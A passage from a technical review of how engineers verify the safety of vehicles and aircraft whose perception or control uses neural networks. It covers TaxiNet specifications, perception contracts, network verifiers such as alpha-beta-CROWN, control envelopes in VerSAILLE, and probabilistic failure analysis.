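An assumption about sequences is awkward to use with ordinary test data, because the images have to come in order. The group therefore also derives *local specifications*, which apply to one image at a time. Each one gives the acceptable estimates for one true state. For "right, nose right", in metres and degrees, it reads as follows. If the aircraft is 2.7 to 8 metres right of the line and its nose points 11.66 to 35 degrees to the right, the network must return one of these estimates:

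- at most 2.7 metres from the line on either side, with the nose 11.66 to 35 degrees to the right;
- 2.7 to 8 metres right of the line, with the nose less than about 11.7 degrees from straight;
- 2.7 to 8 metres right of the line, with the nose 11.66 to 35 degrees to the right, which is correct.

All three make the controller turn left. Suppose the aircraft is 3 metres right of the line with its nose 12 degrees to the right. An estimate of 2.6 metres *left* and 34 degrees right is acceptable, although it is wrong by 5.6 metres and 22 degrees. An estimate of 2.6 metres right and 11 degrees right is wrong by only 0.4 metres and 1 degree, but it is unacceptable because it counts as "middle, straight", so the controller steers straight ahead.

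This strictness comes partly from the coarse model, in which one step straight ahead takes the aircraft off the taxiway from anywhere in the right interval. At 5 metres per second, a real aircraft with that heading would need almost five seconds to drift from 3 metres to 8.

The size of an error and the network's accuracy are therefore both poor guides to danger. *Assumption Generation* gives the error rates of one version of TaxiNet on the 11,108 labelled images. If errors in distance and heading are independent, these rates imply that an aircraft in the state "right, nose right" gets the correct estimate only 31% of the time, but one that the local specification allows 74% of the time. The network would therefore violate the specification about one time in four in that state.

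Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a camera and network that meet all the local specifications also satisfy A. Their industrial partner was using the specifications to help work out requirements for the network. The specifications could also make training easier, since developers could reward any harmless estimate, not only the correct one. The group left that idea for future work.

The group could not prove that the camera and TaxiNet satisfy A, which the basic rule writes as the premise ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩. They consider a formal check infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody can precisely model the camera and the conditions around it. Their proof therefore establishes the other premise, ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩, but leaves this one unproven. They propose to test the network against the specifications and to use A as a runtime monitor.

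### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign developed a related approach that also uses data about how the network actually behaves. A perception contract is a map C that gives, for each true state s, the set C(s) of estimates the network may return in that state. Let R be a set of safe states that the system should never leave, and let h(s, e) be the estimate that the camera and network produce in state s under conditions e, such as light and weather. As Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it, a perception contract has to meet two conditions:

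- conformance: for every s in R and every e in the operating domain, h(s, e) is in C(s);
- correctness: for every s in R and every y in C(s), the next state f(s, g(y)) is in R.

Correctness corresponds to ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩ because it concerns only the controller g and the plant f. Conformance concerns only the camera and the network, so it corresponds to ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩. If both hold, R is an invariant, because each conforming estimate keeps the next state in R, and the estimate made there conforms too. The network therefore has to conform only inside R.

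As an example, take a vehicle in a lane 4 metres wide. Its position s is the distance to the right of the centre line, and R contains all positions from −2 to 2 metres. At each step, the controller moves the vehicle back by half the estimated distance y, so s′ = s − y/2. The new position is in R exactly when y is between 2s − 4 and 2s + 4:

| True position s | Estimates in C(s) | Largest permitted error |
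|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −4 to 4 m | 4 m either way |
| 1 m | −2 to 6 m | 3 m too low, 5 m too high |
| 2 m | 0 to 8 m | 2 m too low, 6 m too high |

This is the largest contract that preserves R, and one line of algebra proves it correct. It is harder to prove that the network conforms to it. Suppose the network returns 1.2, 1.9 and 2.4 metres for three images from the right edge of the lane. All three estimates conform. If it returns −0.5 metres for a fourth image, taken at dusk, the vehicle moves to 2.25 metres and leaves the lane. The three good images do not prove that the operating domain contains no such image, which conformance requires.

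### Contracts for a car and a farm robot

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, built maps of this kind for an electric car that keeps to its lane in a simulator. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in the camera image, and conventional code calculates the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading. The researchers considered positions up to 1.2 metres from the centre and headings up to 15 degrees, and divided them into as many as 160 cells. They built the set of acceptable estimates for each cell in three steps:

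1. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the network's typical estimate from the true state, including any systematic bias.
2. A solver found the estimate closest to this prediction that would break the invariant.
3. They accepted all estimates around the prediction up to just below that distance.

The data determine the set's centre, and the safety requirement limits its size. The contract is therefore correct by construction, even if the network performs poorly. The researchers used a program checker to verify the controller's C code with the contract in place of the network. They then measured how many of the network's estimates for new images fell inside the sets.

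With the finest division, more than 90% of the estimates conformed in several cells. Conformance was higher in tests on two-lane roads alone than in tests that also included four- and six-lane roads, so the result depends on how broadly the engineer defines the operating domain. Almost no estimates conformed where the car was centred and well aligned, its safest position.

This odd result comes from the chosen invariant, which required that the car's deviation from the lane centre, measured by distance and heading together, never increase. In the example above, a vehicle to the right of the line would meet a similar requirement only if y were between 0 and 4s. At 1 centimetre from the line, the estimate would have to be between 0 and 4 centimetres, and no camera system is that accurate. Hsieh and colleagues then tried an invariant that only keeps the deviation below a fixed limit. The problem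 at the centre disappeared, but conformance stayed low in cells where the car was far from the centre and pointed outwards. An unnecessarily strict invariant can thus make a safe network look unsafe.

The researchers found the same pattern, with the strict type of invariant, for a farm robot that drives between rows of maize. The robot uses a different network from the car's and moves differently.

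Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, gave the contracts their name and studied the same two vehicles. They replaced the round sets with logical formulas, which a pair of programs finds automatically. A learner receives pairs of true states and network estimates that preserve the invariant, and proposes a formula that includes them all. A solver searches for a pair that satisfies the formula but breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the learner has to exclude that pair and propose a new formula. One of the resulting contracts is:

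if y + θ + d + ψ ≥ 0.163, then y + θ − ψ ≥ 0.859 and y + θ + d + ψ < 0.415; otherwise θ + ψ < 0.132.

Here y and θ are the true distance and heading, and d and ψ are the estimates. The estimates have the opposite sign, so perfect estimates are d = −y and ψ = −θ. Both sums in the "otherwise" case are then zero, and the contract accepts the estimates. A person could check this formula but would be unlikely to come up with it.

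On some training images, the network's estimates led the car out of its lane, mainly when the car was near the edge and pointing outwards. For those regions, the researchers built contracts only from the images with harmless estimates. They report that their contracts also fitted new images well.

Even correctness was not fully proved in every case. Rounding and approximated trigonometric functions sometimes caused the solver to return false counterexamples, which the formula already excluded. If it returned only these, the researchers accepted the contract, though they acknowledge that this is not strictly a proof.

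### Finding the conditions for a safe landing

If a network performs badly in some conditions, there may be no useful contract for the whole operating domain. In *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues therefore search for the conditions in which one does exist. In their main case study, a simulated aircraft approaches a runway from 2.3 kilometres away and 120 metres up, and has to stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway. A network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric algorithm uses them to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. The researchers vary the brightness of the surroundings and the angle of the sun.

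The DaRePC algorithm fits a contract to sampled images so that it covers a chosen share of the estimates. It then computes all the positions the aircraft could reach if every estimate satisfied the contract. If some of these positions are outside the boxes, the algorithm splits the set of starting positions into smaller sets, drops the lighting conditions with the worst estimates and repeats the process.

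After 12 rounds, all the computed positions were inside the boxes. The algorithm had dropped many conditions with very weak or very strong light. It had also dropped a region of ordinary brightness, which surprised the researchers until they found that sun glare was hiding the points on the runway. In dim surroundings, the sun at the same angle provided enough extra light for the network to work reliably.

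In a second case study, a drone flew through a sequence of gates in varying fog and darkness. The researchers then simulated both systems with their real perception software:

| | Landing | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled estimates that conformed | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Safe runs in accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs in rejected conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The algorithm clearly separated good conditions from bad ones. But the definition requires every estimate to conform, so the proof does not apply at 92.4%. The network produced about 30,000 estimates during the 30 safe landings, and about 410 of them, an average of 14 per landing, were outside the contract. One aircraft left the set of positions the algorithm had computed as reachable, although it stayed inside the boxes. The evidence that these landings were safe therefore comes mostly from the simulations rather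 than the proof. Li and colleagues also note that their measured conformance carries over to real operation only if the conditions there follow the same distribution as the samples.

### What each approach needs and leaves open

TaxiNet's local specifications are a kind of perception contract, because they give a set of acceptable estimates for each true state. Because only seven states are reachable, the largest possible contract fits in a short table. For continuous positions and nonlinear motion, Astorga and colleagues warn that the largest contract may be too complex to express in a reasonable logic, so they look for a smaller one and use images to decide which estimates it must include.

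| | Weakest assumption | Perception contract |
|---|---|---|
| Controller and plant | Finite-state model | Equations or program code |
| Data | None | Images with known true states |
| Access to the network | None | Engineers must be able to run it |
| Result | All acceptable sequences of estimates | A set of acceptable estimates for each state, fitted to the network |
| Left unproved | That the camera and network satisfy the assumption | That they conform on images outside the sample |

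In both cases, the engineer also has to show that the model of the plant covers the real vehicle's motion.

Păsăreanu and colleagues object that the 2022 method gives no strong guarantee for the whole system and only measures how close the network is to its approximation. Li and colleagues object that weakest assumptions take no account of the actual perception system. Both objections are fair. A weakest assumption can be computed before the network exists, which makes it useful as a requirement, but the available network may violate it often, as TaxiNet does. A contract fitted to a network is more likely to describe what that network does, but it requires collecting images, and the fit is weak evidence of how the network behaves in conditions those images do not cover.

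Later work extends perception contracts, but conformance still relies on samples. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, use a function that measures how far the system is from its desired behaviour. Every estimate the contract allows must make this function decrease, so that an aircraft converges on its path as well as staying within limits. They show that this strictly generalises the contracts of 2022 and 2023, and they applied it to landing with simulated and Google Earth images. Miao and colleagues use contracts in reverse during operation, to work out which true states could have produced an estimate. This prevented 33 of 45 simulated driving failures, and they suspect that imperfect conformance explains the rest. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) also builds its model of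 perception from sample runs, but adds a separate step to validate the guarantee for deployment conditions.

Another line of research tries to prove something about the network itself by modelling the images it receives. In 2022, the largest images Hsieh and colleagues knew of in such a proof were 16 by 16 pixels, in black and white. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, describe mathematically how the image changes with the state of the system, and compute bounds on all the states the system can reach. This removes the need to test conformance on samples, but the guarantee depends on real images matching the description. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) still describes traditional verification tools as too computationally demanding for networks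 of realistic size, and presents approximating the perception module as a practical alternative.

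## How is a network that makes the control decisions brought into the proof?

Proving properties of a perception network is hard largely because its input is an image. A network that chooses commands often receives only a few numbers, such as a distance and a speed. A verifier, a program that proves statements about networks, can bound the output of such a network over a whole range of inputs. An engineer can then prove both premises of the basic rule, including the premise about the network, which remained unproven for TaxiNet.

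### Bounding a network's output

Many networks consist of neurons that compute a weighted sum of their inputs and replace a negative result with zero. The second step is called ReLU, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. As an example, take a controller with one input x, which lies between 0 and 2, two hidden neurons and an output neuron that only computes a weighted sum:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(x − 1)

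y = h₁ − 2h₂

The command y rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 1 to 2. Suppose a command is safe if it is between −0.5 and 1.5. Every command of this network is safe, but the verifier has to prove this without trying each x.

The simplest method passes ranges through the network. If h₁ is between 0 and 2 and h₂ is between 0 and 1, then y is between −2 and 2. This range for y is correct but too wide to prove safety. Its upper limit combines h₁ = 2 with h₂ = 0, although no x produces both values.

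The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN avoids much of this error by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the input. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain that it encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the neuron's weighted sum z is between a negative number l and a positive number u, then for any α from 0 to 1:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

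If the range of z doesn't cross zero, ReLU is itself a straight line and the verifier doesn't need to approximate it. In the example, this makes h₁ exactly x. For h₂, the sum x − 1 runs from −1 to 1, so h₂ is between α(x − 1) and x/2. Inserting these bounds into the formula for y gives:

x − 2(x/2) ≤ y ≤ x − 2α(x − 1).

The left side is always 0. With α = 0, the right side is x, which can be as large as 2, so the proof still fails. With α = ½, the right side is always 1, so the command is between 0 and 1 and the proof succeeds. The verifier can search for a good α automatically.

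It can also split the input range. For x between 0 and 1, h₂ is always zero and y = x. For x between 1 and 2, y = 2 − x. The bounds are exact on both halves, whatever the value of α. For larger networks, alpha-beta-CROWN keeps splitting the pieces it can't yet decide, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of them at once. The verifier also searches for inputs that violate the property. It ends with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

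Splitting works best with few inputs. Halving the range of every input gives 4 pieces for two inputs and about 2 million for 21. A TaxiNet image has 216,000 numbers, each a separate input, so halving every range would give a piece count more than 65,000 digits long. Verifiers therefore try to split only the inputs that affect the bound most.

### From one command to unlimited time

A bound on a network's commands doesn't show where they take the vehicle. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) gives aircraft collision avoidance as a cautionary example. Several groups had verified properties of collision-avoidance networks by analyzing only the networks, but other researchers later found flights on which such networks led to near mid-air collisions.

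To check the whole control loop over a limited period, a verifier starts with a set of possible states. It bounds the network's commands over this set, computes a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats both steps. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that period.

The approximation errors can grow with every step. Suppose a vehicle starts up to 1 metre from the centre of its lane, and at each step its network moves it halfway back to the centre. After ten steps, the vehicle is within a millimetre of the centre. A verifier that records only ranges computes a position between −1 and 1 and a correction between −0.5 and 0.5, so it puts the next position between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, its range extends almost 58 metres to either side. More precise methods slow this growth, but Teuber and colleagues note that the resulting guarantees typically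 cover seconds rather than minutes or hours, whereas a cruise control should be safe on a trip of any length.

A proof for unlimited time needs an invariant. Sometimes the verifier finds one by itself, because every state it computes for the next step already lies in the current set. An engineer can also propose a barrier function h, which is positive inside the invariant and zero on its edge. The verifier then checks that, everywhere in the invariant:

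rate of change of h ≥ −k·h, for some fixed k > 0.

On the edge, the right side is zero, so h cannot fall below zero and the system cannot leave. Li and colleagues show that this condition is an inequality over a range of states, so the same bounding method applies. The hard part is finding a suitable h.

### Control envelopes

Control engineers have already used invariants to prove the safety of many systems without neural networks. Teuber and colleagues developed VerSAILLE to reuse these proofs. It relies on a control envelope, the set of commands that an engineer has proved safe in each state.

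In their main example, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. Let d be the gap between them, c the speed at which the gap closes, B the strongest braking and T the longest time between two decisions. The invariant is:

d > 0 and c² ≤ 2Bd.

Inside it, full braking still prevents a collision. The envelope always allows full braking. It allows weaker braking b, or acceleration if b is negative, when the car would still satisfy the invariant after T seconds:

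(c − bT)² < 2B(d − cT + bT²/2).

Another condition ensures that the cars don't collide between two decisions.

In the earlier braking example, c is 20 m/s, B is 5 m/s² and T is 0.1 seconds, so the invariant requires a gap of at least 40 metres. At 41 metres, the car must not coast, because the gap would be only 39 metres at the next decision. It must brake at between about 2.5 and 5 m/s². Above 42 metres it may coast, which matches the limit in the earlier proof. Within the envelope, the network can choose the command that is most comfortable or saves the most energy.

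VerSAILLE has three steps:

1. An engineer proves that every controller that stays inside the envelope keeps the system safe for unlimited time. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with continuous motion, and a theorem prover called KeYmaera X checks it.
2. A method called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that states which commands are allowed in which states.
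3. A verifier searches for a state inside the invariant in which the network's command violates the formula. If no such state exists, the system with the network is safe for unlimited time.

This is the basic assume-guarantee rule. M1 is the physical system, M2 is the network, and A is the statement that the command is inside the envelope whenever the state is inside the invariant. Step 1 proves ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩, and step 3 proves ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩. Developers who retrain the network have to repeat only step 3.

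Step 3 needs a special verifier because the formulas contain squares and products, while the fastest network verifiers accept only linear conditions. The researchers' tool, N3V, approximates the curved boundaries with straight lines, divides the inputs into regions and passes each region to a linear verifier. It then checks any counterexample against the original formula. For one of the aircraft networks described below, the approximation produced only false alarms, so this exact check was needed to prove safety.

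### Cruise control, aircraft and an airship

Teuber and colleagues trained two cruise-control networks, one with two layers of 64 neurons and one with four such layers. Each N3V analysis took 47 to 300 seconds. N3V found that the larger network issued an unsafe command for about 3% of inputs, and the researchers confirmed in simulation that some of these commands led to a crash. They retrained the larger network twice, starting some training runs in the unsafe regions. N3V then proved it safe everywhere except at very small gaps, where an emergency brake can take over.

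The researchers also tried four tools that analyse the whole loop for a limited time. One of them, NNV, took 711 seconds to prove the larger network safe for 0.1 seconds, starting from 0.009% of the states. The other three reached no result. N3V took 124 seconds to produce a guarantee with no time limit for the retrained network. The comparison is uneven because N3V starts from a finished proof about the car's motion, which the other tools have to analyse themselves. Still, an engineer who already has such a proof benefits greatly from using it.

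The largest networks in the study give pilots advice on how to avoid another aircraft, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Each has six layers of 45 neurons, and there is a separate network for each previous piece of advice. The analysis assumed that the other aircraft stays level, and it ignored the message "clear of conflict". Two of the eight networks were safe, which took about 20 minutes each to prove. The other six were unsafe. For each of them, N3V took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours to map all the unsafe regions, and found between 5,259 and 49,428. In one case, a network reversed its advice to climb, and a near-collision followed six seconds later. When the other aircraft was climbing or descending, even the two "safe" networks had counterexamples.

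In the last case study, a network steers an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, the network flew the airship for 30,000 time steps without a crash. N3V still found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space, and its 4.1-hour analysis produced 72 regions with concrete counterexamples. The simulator drew the gusts at random, and the dangerous sequences were so rare that none appeared in the test.

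A command outside the envelope does not always lead to an accident, since an envelope may also exclude harmless commands. A proof that the network stays inside the envelope is stronger evidence, but it depends on assumptions. The proof in the cruise-control example assumes that the network receives the true gap and speed, and that the car in front never brakes.

### A racing car on any track

VerSAILLE divides the proof between the network and the physical system. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) divides it along the route instead. The system studied is a simulated F1/10, a small autonomous racing car that must not touch the walls of its track. The car drives at up to 2.4 m/s and measures its distance to the walls with laser beams. Its steering network receives these distances directly, so the network handles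 both perception and control.

The researchers built tracks from five kinds of segment: a straight, 90-degree turns to the left and right, and 120-degree turns to the left and right. Ten segments can follow one another in almost 10 million orders, so nobody could verify every track separately. Each segment q instead has a precondition Pre(q), which is a set of states in which the car may enter, and a postcondition Post(q), which is a set of states in which it may leave. The proof has two parts:

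- from every state in Pre(q), the car reaches Post(q) without touching a wall;
- every state in Post(q) is also in the precondition of any segment that can follow.

A car that starts in a precondition therefore completes any sequence of segments safely. The precondition is the assumption for each segment, and the previous segment guarantees that it holds.

Two steering networks, each with two layers of 64 neurons, were enough for all five segments. One handles 90-degree turns and straights, and the other handles 120-degree turns. For left turns, the car mirrors the inputs and the steering command. A set of small networks predicts the segment type from the laser readings. These predictions are sometimes wrong when a turn is far away, so the researchers verified the steering and prediction networks together, without assuming that the predictions are correct.

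The pre- and postconditions are narrow. A program proposed them from simulated runs, and the researchers enlarged them slightly for the proof. In the program's version, the car enters a segment between 75 and 83 centimetres from the left wall of a track 1.5 metres wide, and its heading is within a quarter of a degree of straight. Even so, the verifier had to divide each turn into 1,000 cases:

| Segment | Cases | Average time per case | Time spent on the networks |
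|---|---|---|---|
| 90° right | 1,000 | 5.80 h | 0.31 h |
| 90° left | 1,000 | 7.08 h | 0.35 h |
| 120° right | 1,000 | 12.22 h | 0.58 h |
| 120° left | 1,000 | 11.41 h | 0.53 h |
| Straight, first part | 20 | 0.93 h | 0.04 h |
| Straight, repeating part | 1 | 0.04 h | 0.002 h |

Verifying the four turns took about 36,500 hours of computation. That is roughly 19 days on the researchers' 80-core machine if each case occupied one core. Only about 5% of the time went into the networks. Much of the difficulty came from the laser beams, because the verifier has to analyze separate cases whenever a beam could hit more than one wall. The researchers used 21 beams instead of the sensor's 1,081 because the work grows exponentially with the number of beams.

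Straights can have any length above a minimum, so the researchers needed induction. They proved that the car reaches a certain set of headings, speeds and positions across the track, and that it keeps returning to this set as it moves forward.

Dividing the track also made training easier. The researchers tried to train a single network for one complete track, with up to 256 neurons per layer, but none of these networks finished a lap.

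### Contracts among learning agents

When several networks act in the same environment, engineers can use the mutual contracts of Adalat and colleagues. Checking all the obligations together produces a list of permitted actions for each agent in each state. Every combination of permitted actions must lead to a state in which all the obligations still hold and every agent has a permitted action.

During training and operation, a shield restricts each agent to its own list. The proof therefore still holds when the networks change as they learn, and nobody has to verify the networks themselves. The agents also don't need a central controller while they operate.

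A second learning process chooses among contracts that have already passed the check, favouring those under which the team earns the most reward. In the earlier example with two agents, if the team earns the most when only agent 1 chooses 1, this process favours the contract that binds agent 2 to 0. An earlier method by Brorholt and colleagues required the agents to be in a fixed order, with each relying only on those before it. The new method has no such restriction, but it needs a finite model of the environment and has to check this model together with all the obligations, so the proof still covers the agents jointly even though they act separately.

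### What current tools can handle

The successful proofs about networks all concern systems that a few numbers can describe:

| Study | Controller | State of the system | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teuber and colleagues, cruise control | Up to 4 layers of 64 neurons | 2 numbers | 47–300 s |
| Teuber and colleagues, aircraft | 6 layers of 45 neurons | 3 numbers, other aircraft level | 0.3–5.5 h |
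| Ivanov and colleagues, racing car | 2 layers of 64 neurons, plus segment prediction | 4 numbers and 21 laser distances | Hours for each of about 4,000 cases |

Teuber and colleagues report that earlier methods for unlimited time had not gone beyond 30 neurons in similar settings.

The tools continue to improve. An annual competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for control systems with neural networks. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) describes better results than the year before, with some tools up to ten times faster. The 2026 round had four tools and 12 benchmarks. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify by including the verifier's bounds in the training objective. Li and colleagues report that, for a simulated drone moving in two dimensions, a controller trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained only on counterexamples.

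A newer approach repairs the controller when verification fails. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use controllers that round their inputs to a finite number of levels. This divides the state space into cells with one command each, so the verifier doesn't have to bound any neuron's output. If the verifier finds a possible accident, their program, ReachECO, looks for the earlier decisions that led to it and changes the commands in as few cells as it can.

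For cruise control, ReachECO repaired and verified five controllers in about 2 seconds each when it was given in advance the states that make a crash unavoidable. Without this information, it took about 19 seconds, and full braking was the only repair it could try. Repeatedly retraining ordinary networks and checking them with Teuber's tool took about half an hour on average. All the repaired cruise controllers are safe for unlimited time in the model. Kresse and colleagues still call systems with more dimensions the most important challenge, and searching many steps back for a repair can require too much computation.

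A failed proof can be hard to interpret. One controller for a simulated car had no accidents in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found a possible accident after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The test runs had almost never visited some of these cells. Those cells may have contained real but rare failures, or the verifier's approximation may have been too coarse to show that the original controller was safe.

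## Can the reasoning handle probabilities as well as worst cases?

A worst-case assumption rules out certain errors completely, which is usually too strict for a camera. TaxiNet and the landing software both produced estimates outside the permitted sets, and one such estimate voids the proof even if it does no harm. Watson and colleagues note that an engineer cannot determine from contracts how safe a system is when its network sometimes breaks them.

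A probabilistic assumption replaces "the estimate is never wrong by more than x" with a probability for each estimate in each true state. For the braking car, "every reading is within 2 metres" might become "99.9% of readings are within 2 metres, and the rest can be anything". The conclusion changes from "no failure" to "the failure probability is at most p".

### A Markov chain for TaxiNet

In *Closed-loop Analysis*, Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and TaxiNet with a table of probabilities. They needed to run the network but not to analyse how it works inside. They proceeded in four steps:

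1. They ran TaxiNet on the 11,108 labelled images and sorted the true values and the estimates into five distance intervals and three heading intervals.
2. They counted how often each true value led to each estimate.
3. They divided each count by the number of images with that true value. For example, 7,035 images showed a straight heading, and TaxiNet recognised 4,748 of them as straight, which gives a probability of 4,748/7,035 = 0.675.
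4. They combined these probabilities with the controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion. The result is a Markov chain, a model whose next state depends only on the present one.

The counts for the heading are:

| True heading | Estimate: straight | Estimate: left | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
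| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

TaxiNet is much better at recognising a nose that points left than one that points right. The researchers suspect that the camera's position causes this.

The published probabilities are enough to work out a short run by hand. Suppose the aircraft starts in the middle, pointing straight, and makes three moves. To leave the taxiway on the right, it has to make a mistake each time:

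- In the middle, the controller turns right with probability 0.266, mostly because TaxiNet thinks the nose points left. The aircraft is now right of the line with its nose to the right.
- It should now turn left, but it steers straight ahead with probability 0.199 and reaches the outermost interval.
- It steers straight ahead again with probability 0.172 and leaves the taxiway.

The probability of all three is 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172, or about 0.009. The equivalent path on the left adds less than 0.0001. A similar calculation gives a probability of about 0.017 that the aircraft turns more than 35 degrees away from the line. Both probabilities are much lower than TaxiNet's 30% error rate for heading, because the controller usually gets a chance to correct a mistake.

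For longer runs, the group used PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems. It accounts for every possible path, including rare ones that a simulation can miss, but its result is only as accurate as the probabilities in the table. A calculation for 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds.

### How certain are the probabilities?

Some of the probabilities come from few images. Only 398 images show the aircraft in the outermost interval on the left, and TaxiNet put 101 of them in the correct interval. That is 25%, but the true rate could easily be from 21% to 30%.

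The group therefore used a tool called FACT, which turns the counts into a confidence interval for the whole system's failure probability. FACT could not analyze runs longer than four steps within two hours. To reach four steps, the researchers had to leave out errors that never occurred in the data, such as mistaking a left heading for a right one. They could compare results with and without such errors only for a run of three steps, where the difference was very small. For longer runs, they have only single estimates of the failure probability, with no measure of uncertainty.

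A confidence interval covers only the chance variation in a sample, not later changes in the light, the weather or the camera.

### Separate models for bright and dark

The table for TaxiNet averages over all lighting conditions. Watson and colleagues divided Boeing's images into bright and dark groups and built a table for each. They also counted the distance and heading estimates as a pair, whereas the earlier model drew them independently, although both come from the same image.

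TaxiNet makes more errors in the dark, and different ones. When the aircraft was in the middle and pointing straight, the network gave the correct answer for 964 bright images and returned "middle, nose left" for 44. For dark images, its most common answer was the incorrect "middle, nose left", which it returned 621 times, compared with 499 correct answers.

Watson and colleagues call a fixed number of steps under one condition a scenario. Their scenarios for TaxiNet last 20 steps. A program summarises each scenario with two sets of numbers:

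- b(s), the probability of a failure during the scenario if it starts in state s;
- A(s, s′), the probability that the scenario starts in s and ends in s′ without a failure.

To chain two scenarios, the program uses the end of the first as the start of the second. The combined failure probabilities are b₁ + A₁b₂, because the system can either fail in the first scenario or survive it and fail in the second. The combined end-state probabilities are A₁A₂. The program computes each scenario's summary only once, and chaining even a long sequence then takes very little time.

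An engineer can also use the summaries to work backwards from a limit on the failure probability to the least demanding condition on the starting state that keeps the system within that limit. This condition is the probabilistic counterpart of a weakest assumption.

For two scenarios in a row, Watson and colleagues report these failure probabilities:

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Failure probability |
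|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled | Pooled | 0.307 |

The aircraft has at least a 90% probability of starting in the middle and pointing straight. Otherwise it may start in any other state, and the figures are for the most dangerous choice.

The pooled model uses all the images together, as the 2023 study did. The failure probability it gives, 0.307, is reasonable as an average. If half of all runs were bright throughout and half were dark throughout, the average would be about 0.29. But a dark run is 18 times as likely to fail as a bright one. An engineer who sees only the pooled figure learns that the system is unsafe, but not that keeping it out of the dark would remove most of the danger.

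Even 0.030 would be far too high for an aircraft. Watson and colleagues caution against taking such figures literally, because their vehicle models are very coarse.

### A bound for any order of scenarios

Engineers often can't predict how the light will change. With two conditions, there are already 1,024 possible sequences of ten scenarios. Watson and colleagues therefore prove a rule that covers all of them at once. It needs a condition φ on the probabilities of the starting states and a number ε, such that for every scenario:

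- if φ holds at the start, the failure probability during the scenario is at most ε;
- φ holds again at the end, among the runs that have not failed.

The failure probability over k scenarios, in any order, is then at most:

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

The condition φ works like an invariant. Each scenario starts with φ true, so the system survives it with probability at least 1 − ε, and the survival probabilities multiply. Multiplying them doesn't require the scenarios to be independent, because the bound ε holds for every starting state that φ allows.

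An example adapted from the paper has one scenario and two states, a risky one and a safer one. The system fails with probability 0.2 from the risky state and 0.1 from the safer one. Let φ be the condition that the system starts in the risky state with a probability of at most one half. The failure probability is then at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. To complete the example, suppose that the system ends in the risky state with probability 0.6 if it started there, and 0.2 if it started in the safer state. After an even start, the risky state then accounts for 0.4 of the 0.85 that survive, or 47%, so φ holds again. With ε = 0.15, the bound grows quickly:

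| Scenarios (k) | Bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.80 |

A bound of 0.80 is of little use for showing that a system is safe, but in this example it is close to the exact value. If the system stays in the safer state with probability 0.7 and is equally likely to start in either state, the exact failure probability after ten scenarios is 0.79.

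The bound can be much too high when the scenarios differ, because the same ε applies to all of them and has to cover the most dangerous one. For TaxiNet in any mixture of bright and dark, Watson and colleagues proved the rule's conditions with ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 0.97 for ten scenarios. For bright light alone, they proved them with ε = 0.01 and a stricter starting condition, which gives 0.096. If an aircraft meets both starting conditions and taxis only in bright light, its failure probability is at most 0.096, but an engineer who can't rule out darkness has to use 0.97.

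The group also applied the method to a simulated racing car, with a left turn, a right turn and a straight as the scenarios. From a good starting position, the failure probability was 0.338 for four left turns, 0.069 for four right turns and zero for four straights. The designer could therefore allow the car on clockwise tracks and improve its left turns first. For any mixture of right turns and straights, the rule works with ε = 0.13. Adding left turns raises ε to 0.74.

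The zero for straights means that the test data contained no misreading that could cause a crash. This result is weaker than the proof by Ivanov and colleagues for a similar car, which covers every laser reading that their model of the track allows. The racing car's model also assumes that the car always knows which kind of segment it is on, which the earlier proof did not assume. However, the summaries for the racing car took six minutes rather than thousands of hours.

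### Errors that come together

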